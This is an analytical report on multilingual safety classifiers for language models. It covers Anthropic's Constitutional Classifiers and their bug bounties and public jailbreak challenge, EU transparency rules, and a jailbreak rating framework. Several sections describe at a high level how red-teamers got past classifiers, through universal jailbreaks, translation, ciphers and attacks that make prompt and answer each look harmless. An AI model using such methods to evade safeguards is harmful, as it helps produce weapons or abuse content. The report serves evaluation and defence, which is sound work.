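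Alibaba's published averages use whichever mode, strict or loose, scored higher on each test. On seven English prompt sets, that gives Qwen3Guard-8B an average of 90.0. With one mode throughout, the average is 86.2 (strict) or 86.3 (loose), slightly below PolyGuard's 87.0. The Chinese average also flatters Qwen3Guard because it includes Alibaba's own test of politically sensitive topics, a category in Qwen3Guard's policy that other developers may not have meant to cover. Qwen3Guard leads PolyGuard by 17 points on Chinese prompts, but by only 5 without that test.

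Smaller models save money, but their scores drop mostly in languages other than English. The smallest Qwen3Guard, with 0.6 billion parameters, scored 90.2 on English RTP-LX prompts in strict mode, only 2 points below the 8-billion-parameter version. In the pooled languages it scored 72.2, which was 12 points below the larger version. A developer who compared the two only in English would see little reason to pay for the larger one. A small model can do better, though. Nemotron 3.5, with only 4 billion parameters, has the highest score on pooled-language prompts in Calvi and colleagues' table.

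A classifier's delay depends on how much it writes as well as on its size. Microsoft's *gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* page lists 21 billion parameters, of which 3.6 billion are active at a time. The model therefore needs only slightly more computation per token than Shieldstral, but far more memory. Output length makes a larger difference, because Shieldstral stops after one token, while gpt-oss-safeguard first writes out its reasoning. Calvi and colleagues ran it at its highest reasoning setting, so its good multilingual scores came with the longest delay.

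Checking an answer while the LLM is still writing it also takes extra computation. An ordinary guard model has to reread the answer so far at each check. Checking a 320-token answer every 32 tokens therefore means reading 32 + 64 + … + 320 = 1,760 tokens, or 5.5 times the length of the answer. Alibaba's streaming version of Qwen3Guard reads each token once. For the smallest model, the streaming version's F1 on English prompts in strict mode was almost the same as the ordinary version's (91.1 versus 90.2), but in the pooled languages it was much lower (61.5 versus 72.2).

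OpenAI uses smaller, faster classifiers to choose which content its internal policy-reading model checks, which limits the computation required. It also sometimes runs the model in the background so that users don't wait. Using smaller classifiers this way can bring the language gap back, because if one misses a harmful message in Tamil, the larger model never checks it, however well it handles Tamil.

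## Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers under red-teaming

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers cover a much narrower range of harms than the guard models from Alibaba and NVIDIA. They target chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and Anthropic trained them to recognise dangerous requests in many phrasings and languages. Anthropic also had people deliberately try to break them, a practice called red-teaming. The first version blocked over 95% of attacks in an automated test, but a team in a later public challenge found one method that got past the classifiers on all eight questions. Red-teamers testing the 2026 version found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts. Neither of Anthropic's papers reports results by language.

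### From a written list to a classifier

Anthropic's main concern was the universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly all harmful questions in a field. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) argue that a novice would need such a method to make a weapon, because the work has many steps and a novice can't tell when an answer is wrong.

Training starts from a "constitution", which consists of written lists of forbidden and permitted content. For chemical weapons, the forbidden list includes acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals. The permitted list includes school chemistry and the properties of household products. It also includes harmful requests that have nothing to do with chemistry, such as making a fake ID, because this classifier is not meant to catch them.

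An LLM without safety training writes questions about the items on both lists, along with harmful and harmless answers. Anthropic then creates more examples by translating these, paraphrasing them, rewriting them in known attack styles, or combining several of these changes. Adding examples generated from the permitted list made the classifiers more than 40% more robust, probably because they could better distinguish harmless chemistry from forbidden chemistry.

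One classifier checks the prompt and another checks the answer as the LLM writes it. After each token, the output classifier estimates whether the full answer will be harmful, and the system stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold. Text already on the user's screen can't be taken back, so training gradually shifts from the current estimate to the highest one so far:

p = (1 − ω) × current estimate + ω × highest estimate so far

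The weight ω starts at 0 and reaches 1 three-quarters of the way through training. At first, the classifier learns from every token, which keeps training stable. Later, the formula matches real use, where one high estimate ends the answer. In a check of about 10,000 attacks, the output classifier stopped the answer too late to prevent harm in 1.17% of cases.

### Automated tests and their cost

For the automated test, Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers on the chemical-weapons list and used them to guard Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They built jailbreak prompts around ten forbidden questions and kept only the prompts that drew a harmful answer from a model without safety training, so the remaining prompts were working attacks. Shan and Yang had not established this for their translated prompts. The attacks succeeded 86% of the time against Claude alone and 4.4% with the classifiers.

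The result is good evidence of transfer between attack styles, because the test included 5,681 attempts that were altered in ways absent from the training data. It is less clear how much these attempts contributed to the headline figure, because the paper describes its figures as results on held-out attempts, while Anthropic's announcement, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), attributes them to 10,000 generated prompts. The team also chose the two thresholds that caught the most attacks in its own jailbreak dataset, subject to limits on false alarms, which probably makes the result look slightly better than it is.

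In a separate experiment, classifiers trained on more kinds of change generally caught more attacks at the same false-positive rate. But the experiment varied only the number of kinds, so it doesn't show how much translation contributed.

Sharma and colleagues also compared the trained classifiers, which used Claude 3.5 Haiku, with the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which they prompted to act as the classifier in three ways, one of which included 32 worked examples. All three prompted versions let more attacks through, refused more ordinary traffic and cost more to run. Training may therefore be worthwhile for a fixed and narrow policy, although models built to read policies, such as gpt-oss-safeguard, might reduce that advantage.

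The classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. In a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, they raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, but the increase was not statistically significant. The effect was larger in 1,000 real conversations about chemistry, where the classifiers blocked 3.4% in addition to the 3.6% that Claude had refused by itself. They flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general exam benchmark, but 26% of those in GPQA, a much harder one.

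### The bug bounty

Anthropic had already tested an earlier prototype through a bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find flaws. It invited 405 people, and 183 actively participated. Sharma and colleagues estimate from usage logs that participants spent 4,720 hours on it, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. A participant could earn up to $15,000 for a method that got answers to ten forbidden questions. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail of one from an unguarded model.

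None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions. Nine answered more than six at the half-detail standard, but none answered more than five in full detail. None of the successful reports relied on well-known universal jailbreaks, which suggests that the prototype handled familiar attack styles well and that participants had to find new ones. After reading the best reports, Sharma and colleagues concluded that many of the answers had scored well but had little practical use, which may be right but is the developer's own judgement.

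The prototype achieved this partly by refusing about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. At that rate, it would have blocked many attacks just by refusing so much. Anthropic couldn't have released that system, so the bounty provides little evidence of how well a usable one would have resisted attacks.

An improved version refused about 1.7% of ordinary traffic and let through even fewer prompts from a sample of the bounty attempts than the prototype had. But participants had written those prompts to beat the prototype, and nobody had yet tried to adapt their attacks to the new version.

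### The public challenge

Anthropic ran a public challenge from 3 to 10 February 2025, with eight questions about chemical weapons. It counts 339 serious participants, meaning those who got past at least the first question, and estimates that they spent 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats.

Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days. Four entrants did so in the last two days. Anthropic judged that one of them, a two-person team, had found a universal jailbreak, and it called another entrant's method borderline.

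In the automated test, by contrast, no single rewording had drawn answers to all ten questions, which Sharma and colleagues took as a sign of protection against universal jailbreaks. But the attacks in that test, like Young's new prompts, did not adapt to the system's responses, while people in the challenge could learn from each refusal and needed only one method that worked.

The challenge was in some ways easier for attackers than real life. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, which someone making a weapon could find out only by trying it. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal operation it could patch weaknesses and investigate accounts that kept triggering the classifiers.

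### Does a partial jailbreak matter?

The software developer Simon Willison objected to the bounty's all-or-nothing goal, arguing that a method which worked on only some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps. Sharma and colleagues' reply, in effect, is a simple model of a process with many steps. They assume that an unguarded LLM gives a novice a 95% chance of completing each step. With the classifiers, the novice gets a full answer 60% of the time and a partial one, with a 50% chance of success, the other 40%. The chance of completing a step is then

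0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.50 = 0.77

If the chance of completing each step falls from 95% to 77%, the chance of finishing a 50-step process falls from about 8% to about 2 in a million. For a five-step process, it falls only from 77% to 27%. These figures are based on the assumption that nobody can recover from a failed step by asking another question, which Sharma and colleagues admit is unrealistic.

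Willison's objection is therefore weak for long, difficult projects but strong for short ones. It is stronger still for the harms that moderation services usually handle. A single threatening message can do harm on its own, so the absence of a universal jailbreak would do little to reassure a company moderating harassment.

### What changed in 2026

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report that further testing exposed a weakness in checking prompts and answers separately. Some attacks made each look harmless by itself. These attacks also made the LLM less capable. One lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a difficult science exam from 74% to 49%, and another lowered it to 32%. The gap between the two worried the researchers because it suggested that attackers could find methods that reduce accuracy less.

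Anthropic first added an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the prompt. It cost 50% more to run than the old pair of classifiers. To save money, Anthropic added a smaller classifier that checked every exchange and passed only the suspicious ones, about a tenth of the traffic, to the larger one. Many false alarms were acceptable in the first stage because its flags led to a second check instead of a refusal.

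The final version replaces the small classifier with a probe, which reuses calculations that the guarded LLM makes anyway. The probe multiplies each of the LLM's internal activations by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability of harm. This costs almost nothing. The researchers trained it on averages over 16 consecutive tokens, so that one odd word would not trigger a flag. It passes about 5.5% of exchanges to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, and the system combines both raw scores:

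final score = 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier

Combining the classifiers helps because they tend to make different mistakes. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the whole system adds roughly 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4.

Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs in further bounties, each with eight target questions. They counted an attack as a serious vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of the questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. The table gives costs relative to the old design, which they rebuilt for the comparison.

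| Design | Serious vulnerabilities | Per million attempts | Relative cost | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 18.7 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 | 8.8 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage classifiers | 5 in 569,000 | 8.8 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Final version with probe | 1 in 198,000 | 5.1 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

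The final design clearly uses much less compute than the old one. Its refusal rate is about a third lower than that of the rebuilt old design in the table, a smaller improvement than Anthropic suggests. Anthropic's announcement reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the 0.38% comes from the 2025 paper. Both intermediate designs had lower refusal rates than the final one.

### How far the vulnerability counts can be trusted

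The final version has the lowest vulnerability rate, but a rate based on one discovery is weak evidence. At the old design's rate, red-teamers would find an average of 3.7 serious vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts. If attempts were independent, they would find one or none about 12% of the time. The three newer designs together had 8 serious vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, less than half the old rate, which is better evidence that reading the prompt and answer together helps.

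The bounties also differed. For the last two designs, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top reward to $35,000 and gave participants sample questions with grading guides. These changes probably made the testers more effective, so the comparison probably understates the improvement. The designs also guarded different Claude models, though Cunningham and colleagues doubt that this made much difference, at least between the first two designs.

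Testers found no universal jailbreak in the final version, but this is limited evidence that it is more robust than the old design. They had found four attacks that each got the old design to answer all eight questions at the half-detail standard. If the final version were equally vulnerable, testers would still find no such attack in 198,000 attempts about a third of the time.

In the bounty for the two-stage design, no attack got the model to answer all eight questions in detail similar to an unguarded model's. But Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that expert testers outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for that design, using automated tools and substantial effort. A determined group with such tools might have found one in the final version too. Cunningham and colleagues thank the UK and US governments' AI testing bodies and the research group FAR.AI for red-teaming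 various versions, but do not give their results.

Even so, these tests are more demanding than most tests that other developers report for their classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues warn that a developer who relies only on synthetic benchmarks can overfit to a limited set of cases. A benchmark that includes harmless items can measure both recall and false alarms, and another team can repeat it on a competing classifier. Red-teaming measures how much effort it takes to break one system, and the result depends on who tried and what they were paid.

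### Languages

The training data and the automated attacks both included translations, and the grader could score answers in other languages. Sharma and colleagues show it grading an answer in French. But they don't list the languages they used, and the averages could hide a serious failure in one of them. If 4% of the attempts were in one language and all of them succeeded, the overall success rate could still be 4.4%.

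Red-teaming doesn't establish how well the classifiers work across languages. Anthropic scored applicants for the first bounty on effort, skill and ethics, but not on the languages they spoke. Its list of the most successful strategies in the public challenge doesn't mention translation, which might mean that translated attacks failed or that few people tried them.

Anthropic's classifiers may transfer across languages better than general moderation classifiers do, because a nerve agent is the same substance in every country, whereas insults depend on local idiom. They also come from capable multilingual LLMs. But training on translations does not guarantee good results in every language. It helped NVIDIA's Nemotron but made GovTech's classifier worse in Tamil.

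Speakers of less common languages might also face more false alarms. The input classifier is instructed to flag completely unintelligible text and attempts to teach the LLM a cipher or a new language. These rules make sense against attackers who hide their meaning, but a classifier that handles Khmer poorly might mistake an ordinary Khmer message for disguised text, or flag a user for explaining Khmer words. The published refusal rates are averages over all traffic, so such errors would barely affect them.

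### A further check on real conversations

Anthropic has since added a layer that monitors real use. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Claude receives a short instruction after each answer to assess whether the conversation involved a harmful request. The assessment covers misuse in general, not just weapons. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* reports that the assessments go to offline review and do not block anything, so Anthropic still relies on other safeguards to stop harmful exchanges as they happen.

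On Claude Fable 5, a 2026 model, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. Its false-positive rate was 1%, which would be high for a system that refused requests but is more tolerable for one that only selects conversations for review.

Because the check runs on much of Claude's worldwide traffic, it could reveal attacks in languages that no paid tester tried. But the 78% figure measures agreement with another classifier, so a harmful conversation in Khmer that both classifiers failed to flag would not count as a miss.

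## What providers and EU law disclose by language and by attack type

Customers can't repeat Anthropic's bounties or OpenAI's forty-language test, so they depend on what providers disclose. The most detailed disclosure rules are in the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), a law on how online services handle illegal and harmful content. It requires very large platforms to report the accuracy of their automated moderation in each official EU language. But the rule covers moderation on a platform's own service, not classifiers sold to other companies, and its wording seems to exempt ChatGPT. A new industry framework for rating jailbreaks measures how dangerous a successful attack is, not how many attacks a classifier catches.

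### Levels, changes and combined figures

A safety figure can be a level, such as a recall of 60%, or a change from an earlier model. It can describe a classifier, the LLM it protects, or the two together. OpenAI's 42% figure is a classifier's improvement over an earlier model. Its gpt-oss-safeguard report gives exam scores for 14 languages, but these don't measure classification. Anthropic's figures are 86% for Claude without classifiers and 4.4% with them. The difference shows how much the classifiers added in that test, averaged over all its languages and attack styles.

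A single figure for the whole system can hide a failing classifier. Suppose an LLM gives harmful answers to 10% of harmful requests in English and 6% in language B. If the classifier stops half of those answers in English but only one in six in B, users receive harmful answers to 5% of harmful requests in both languages. A customer who saw only the 5% figure and used the same classifier with a different LLM would discover its weakness in B only after launch.

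Customers also need to know what a classifier is meant to catch. When Anthropic redeployed Claude Fable 5, it published a detailed list of the cyber harms that the model's classifiers are and are not designed to prevent. Testers can use such a list to avoid counting out-of-scope requests as misses, but it does not show how reliably the classifiers catch in-scope harms.

### What Articles 15 and 42 require

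Article 15 of the DSA requires most online intermediaries, except small companies, to report on their automated moderation, including "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error". Article 42 requires very large online platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to break these indicators down by official EU language.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) provides a spreadsheet for reporting under these duties. Platforms must give accuracy, precision and recall in separate rows for each moderation system, such as a classifier. Reporting all three for each of the EU's 24 official languages makes 72 figures per classifier. Platforms must also justify their choice of indicators and describe how they calculated them. They may add other measures, such as the false-positive rate, which has no row in the spreadsheet.

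The platform counts a code-mixed post under the language of its harmful part. A video with a harmful German soundtrack counts as German even if it has English subtitles, but if the subtitles are also harmful, it counts towards both languages. Posts whose only harmful content is in an image don't count towards any language.

Neither OpenAI nor Amazon publishes recall by language for its moderation service, so the EU template covers more than either company discloses to customers. But it leaves out Arabic, Turkish and other non-official languages that many people in the EU use, and it has no rows for attack styles.

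### How the figures can mislead

The template includes accuracy, precision and recall "for automatically removed content". A platform can estimate precision by checking a sample of removed posts, but to estimate recall it also has to check a sample of the posts it left up, because those include the harmful posts that the classifier missed.

Platforms might use appeals instead, since they already record them. In an invented example, users write 100,000 posts in one language, of which 2,000 are harmful. The classifier removes 1,000 posts, 800 of them harmful and 200 harmless. Users appeal the removal of 40 of the harmless posts, and the platform restores them.

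| Figure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "Accuracy" from appeals | 1 − 40 / 1,000 | 96% |
| Accuracy over all posts | (800 + 97,800) / 100,000 | 98.6% |
| Precision | 800 / 1,000 | 80% |
| Recall | 800 / 2,000 | 40% |

The classifier misses most of the harmful posts, even though both accuracy figures are high. The second figure is high because 98% of posts are harmless, so a classifier that removed nothing would be 98% accurate.

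The appeals figure can also reverse a comparison between languages. Suppose the classifier makes exactly the same errors in another language, but the appeal form is hard to use in that language and only ten authors get their posts restored. The "accuracy" calculated from appeals rises to 99%, so the classifier appears to work best in the language whose speakers find it hardest to appeal.

According to the European Commission, the first reports in the new format came out in February 2026 and covered the second half of 2025. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examined the reports from the eight largest social media platforms in the EU. All eight had problems with formatting, timeliness, consistency and completeness.

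Even a simple figure can be unreliable. YouTube's report gives 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, a country of 18 million people. Trujillo and colleagues calculated a generous upper limit by adding the country's businesses and monthly foreign tourists to its population, and YouTube's figure was still 1.65 times that limit. Google says in the same report that user numbers should generally not exceed the population plus active businesses. It attributes possible overcounting to the difficulty of recognising one person on several devices, but the figures are for signed-in users. Recall is much harder to estimate than the number of users, because someone has to find and label the harmful posts that the classifier missed.

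Outsiders can't check the accuracy figures against the EU's public database of moderation decisions either. The eight platforms submitted 630 million entries for those six months, but the entries contain only metadata, such as the grounds for a decision, and can't be linked to particular posts. A researcher therefore can't tell whether a removal was correct. The database also omits harmful posts that nobody acted on, which are needed to calculate recall.

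The two sources have conflicted before. Trujillo and colleagues cite earlier studies which found that X, Facebook and Instagram reported heavy use of fully automated moderation, while their database entries did not describe the decisions as fully automated. If the two sources disagree about which decisions were automated, it is unclear which decisions the platforms' accuracy figures cover.

### Whether the language rule reaches ChatGPT

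The European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, according to its *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. ChatGPT was already subject to the DSA's general rules, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the additional obligations, which include assessing and reducing risks to minors, mental well-being and elections. The Commission reasoned that ChatGPT is a "hybrid service" because it responds to prompts and can search the web, as quoted in Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA*.

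The designation may not bring a breakdown by language. In the text of Article 42 in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, paragraph 1 requires both very large platforms and very large search engines to report at least every six months. Paragraph 2, which contains the language breakdown, names only platforms. Paragraph 3, on user numbers by country, names both again, so the omission looks deliberate. On this reading, OpenAI must report the overall accuracy of ChatGPT's automated moderation, but not its accuracy in Polish or Greek. Its first report under Article 42 is due around March 2027 and will show how OpenAI interprets the rule.

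It is also unclear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out that the designation is based on ChatGPT's 159.1 million search users in the EU, who are only some of its users. They compare ChatGPT's case to Snapchat's, which the Commission designated for its social network but not its messaging. But the DSA requires OpenAI to assess risks from "related systems", and they argue that the chat function could count as one. Business Standard reports that the Commission will be able to investigate the functions behind ChatGPT and related systems where applicable.

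Researchers may be able to get figures that OpenAI doesn't have to publish. Under Article 40, vetted researchers can request data to study systemic risks and whether a provider's measures against them are adequate. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group, is already using this right to investigate Google's AI summaries of search results. A researcher could plausibly argue that judging whether a filter is adequate includes checking its recall in each language. However, Trujillo and colleagues cite research showing that access under Article 40 has met substantial obstacles.

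### What OpenAI has reported under the DSA

In its Article 15 report for 2024, OpenAI says it uses a "specially trained version" of its Moderation endpoint to check shared ChatGPT conversations and GPTs (customised versions of ChatGPT that users can publish). In the section on accuracy and error, it cites the 42% improvement from its September 2024 announcement.

The 42% figure compares two versions of OpenAI's public model, while the filter on ChatGPT is a special version. It therefore doesn't give the filter's accuracy or possible error rate, which Article 15 requires. OpenAI calls the test "multilingual" in the announcement and "multimodal" in the DSA report. In the report, it also calls the improvement "consistent" across 98% of the languages, but in the announcement it claims only that the new model did better in 98% of them. The announcement's examples include a 6.4-fold gain in Telugu,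 so the gains can't have been similar everywhere.

The section gives no error rate for decisions to close accounts, which OpenAI says usually follow a review by trained staff. OpenAI also says human raters periodically check its automated systems' output. Those checks could provide the precision figures the DSA asks for. They could also provide recall figures if the raters looked at items the classifier had passed.

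OpenAI's 2025 report uses the Commission's template. The *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* discusses automated tools in two general sentences and refers readers to the accompanying spreadsheets for data. The report covers ChatGPT, ChatGPT Search, GPTs, the developer forum and the video generator Sora, but not the Moderation endpoint as a product, so it excludes companies' use of the endpoint to filter their own chatbots.

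### The Jailbreak Rating Framework

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has released a draft system for rating jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes the system's four scores, each from 0 to 3. The first two measure severity and the last two measure likelihood.

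| Score | Meaning of 0 | Meaning of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No better than existing tools | Close to a model with no safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one action or target | Works for at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack |
| Ease of deployment | An expert has to guide it | A novice can run an automated attack |
| Ease of discovery | Needs large sums, special access or infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

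The scores combine into a rating from low to critical. Capability gain matters most and limits how high or low the overall rating can be. A jailbreak that only lets an attacker do what existing tools already allow gets a low rating, however easy it is to use.

Kumari writes in *Explained* that the framework is meant to help organisations decide which successful jailbreaks to fix first. It suits that purpose, but a customer can't use it to compare classifiers. In an invented example, provider A's classifier stops 990 of 1,000 attacks, but one of the ten that get through is rated critical. Provider B's stops 500 of the 1,000, and those that get through are all rated low. The ratings identify A's urgent problem but don't show that A's classifier has a recall of 99% and B's only 50%.

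The scores also don't show which languages a jailbreak works in. Kumari lists translation among the ways attackers hide their intent. If a classifier failed in one language, translating a request would probably score high for ease of discovery, since it takes no special skill. The failure could raise a jailbreak's rating, but a customer couldn't tell from the rating whether Zulu or Bengali was affected. The framework doesn't cover hate speech, self-harm or the other harms that moderation services mostly deal with.

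Ratings from different years won't be comparable, because capability gain is measured against what people can already do with existing models and tools, and that will change as both improve. A jailbreak's rating could drop from 3 to 0 because a freely available model had become equally capable, even if the provider had fixed nothing. This baseline suits measuring added danger, but not tracking whether a classifier is improving. The Forum is accepting comments until 21 December 2026 and, according to Tom's Hardware, advises against relying on the ratings until then.

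Anthropic proposed a similar scale in July, after an incident that made Fable 5 temporarily unavailable. Neither proposal solves the problem of reporting a jailbreak to the company that could fix it. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) argues that researchers have no safe and reliable way to report the jailbreaks they find. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests AI companies' safeguards, so he has first-hand knowledge of the problem and an interest in better reporting channels.

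### Who gets to test

Young left commercial moderation services out of the comparison of guard models because the services' terms restrict adversarial testing. Other researchers, including GovTech's and Hartmann's teams, have tested such services anyway, but the restrictions may still deter researchers without the backing of a government agency or a legal department.

Anthropic's bounties are one way to test with permission, but the company chooses the participants, the questions and the rewards. Data access under the DSA lets researchers choose the question, but it gives them existing data, not permission to attack the system.

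Industry groups can also test many systems at once. MLCommons, which develops shared benchmarks for AI, tested 39 models in its AILuminate Jailbreak benchmark. The benchmark measures the "resilience gap", the difference between a system's ordinary safety score and its score under attack. All 39 scored lower under attack. The two scores show customers how a system performs with and without attacks, but they describe the whole system, so a customer can't tell whether the model or a classifier failed.

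### An audit in thirteen languages

The largest outside audit by language also tested whole systems. In *There is No War in Ba Sing Se*, a paper for the 2026 NDSS security conference, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues collected more than 700,000 answers from 15 LLMs. They machine-translated 1,118 sensitive English statements and questions and had native speakers review the translations. They queried the commercial models through the companies' APIs, using connections in up to 12 countries, and ran the open models on their own servers.

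They distinguish "hard" moderation, an outright refusal, from "soft" moderation, which includes evasive answers, long disclaimers, missing information and changes of subject. The table gives the percentage of answers in each category. Figures marked with an asterisk are calculated from the published ones.

| Prompt language | Hard | Soft | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 13.3 | 14.3 | 27.6 |
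| Zulu | 8.9* | 24.9 | 33.8 |
| Portuguese | 6.6* | 15.8* | 22.4 |

The LLMs refused more often in German and gave evasive or partial answers more often in Zulu. This seems to conflict with the 2023 finding by Yong and colleagues that GPT-4 complied with 53% of harmful requests in Zulu and under 1% in English. But most of the audit's material was political, religious or sexual, and only 6 of its 44 groups of statements contained hate speech or generally unsafe requests. An LLM could easily be too cautious about political topics in Zulu and still comply with too many dangerous requests in that language.

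A moderation rate also doesn't measure recall, because the researchers did not label which statements a system should have refused, and a good system should answer many of the political questions. Not all "soft moderation" is a deliberate safeguard. The category includes irrelevant answers and requests for clarification, which an LLM might give because it didn't understand the Zulu. It also includes answers that reject a hateful statement, such as one in which Gemini disagreed with a claim that gay people are a burden on society and explained why.

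The differences between languages may partly come from the tools that classified the answers. Gemini, GPT-4.1-mini and a small classifier that the researchers had trained judged soft moderation. The small classifier flagged 54% of answers, while Gemini flagged about 16% and GPT-4.1-mini about 17%. Two people reviewed over 12,000 classifications and found the small classifier right in 91% of cases, but the paper gives no accuracy by language. The small classifier's training examples appear to be in English. If it misreads Zulu answers, some of the gap between languages is measurement error from the same transfer problem that affects commercial classifiers.

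Lipphardt and colleagues also found the highest moderation rate on connections from Russia, 33.0% compared with an average of 29.8%, but only DeepSeek, Claude and Grok were available there. The Claude model had the highest moderation rate in the audit, and GPT-4.1, which was unavailable in Russia, had the lowest. The Russian figure may therefore reflect which models were available more than how any of them responded to users there.

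Comparing one model across countries avoids that problem. Gemini 2.5 Flash moderated over 50% of its answers about German politics when accessed through connections from India, about 35% from Germany and about 29% from Brazil. But the researchers sampled up to half of the statements at random, so the statements may have differed between countries, and they ran each query only once.

The test that comes closest to isolating a provider's own safeguards compares DeepSeek V3 accessed through the company's API with the same model run on the researchers' own server. The API version gave soft-moderated answers 26.8% of the time and the local version 23.2%. (The paper's abstract reverses this order, but its detailed results show more soft moderation through the API.) The API version refused outright slightly less often, at 3.5% compared with 4% locally. On religious topics related to China, soft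 moderation and refusals together made up 41.4% of responses through the API and about 24% locally. DeepSeek may filter or instruct the API version differently, though other differences in the set-up could also contribute.

The audit used plain statements without jailbreak wording, so it provides no evidence on attack styles. It also didn't cover the companies' chat apps, which may have safeguards that the APIs lack. The tested models date from 2025 or earlier, and the companies have since released newer ones.

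### What a useful disclosure would contain

Customers could judge whether a classifier's performance carries over to other languages and attack types if its provider published the information in the table below. Most of it already appears in some form in a paper or legal template, but no provider or regulator discussed here brings it all together for a commercial moderation service.

| Information | Why a customer needs it | Closest existing example |
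|---|---|---|
| Model version and test date | Providers can change a service without customers doing anything | OpenAI's dated moderation model |
| Harms in and out of scope | To avoid counting policy differences as misses | Anthropic's list for Fable 5 |
| Results for the classifier alone, on prompts and on answers | The customer may use a different LLM | Guard model papers |
| Recall and false-positive rate at the default threshold, by language | To estimate missed and wrongly blocked messages | DSA template, which requires recall but not false-positive rates |
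| AUPRC by language | To see whether a different threshold would help | OpenAI's forty-language test, which gives only changes |
| Number of items, who wrote or translated them, and who labelled them | To judge whether a gap comes from the test data | GovTech's RabakBench |
| The same requests with and without each attack style, in each language | To separate the effect of language from that of wording | AprielGuard's tests of its own model |
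| Overlap with training data | To spot inflated scores | HiveTraceGuard-Pro's overlap figures |
| Results and hours of adaptive red-teaming, by language | Fixed prompts understate a persistent attacker | Anthropic's bounties, which give no results by language |

The tests would need about 185,000 prompts, fewer than the more than 266,000 that Shan and Yang used. That total covers 385 harmful and 385 harmless requests in each of 24 languages, in plain wording and nine attack styles. If true recall is around 50%, 385 harmful requests would give a margin of error of about 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 385), or 5 percentage points either way. The same number of harmless requests would measure a false-positive rate of 5% to within about 2 points. The greater expense would be paying native speakers to check the translations and labels, especially in languages such as Tamil, where machine translation is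 weak.

Providers might reasonably object to publishing recall by language for weapons-related classifiers, because the figures would show attackers which language to use and a single successful attack could matter a great deal. A provider could share those figures only with vetted testers. The objection is weaker for general moderation services, because an attacker can find a weak language by translating a few prompts and seeing which get through. A company with Tamil-speaking users needs hundreds of labelled messages to measure the same weakness, and may not know to look for it.
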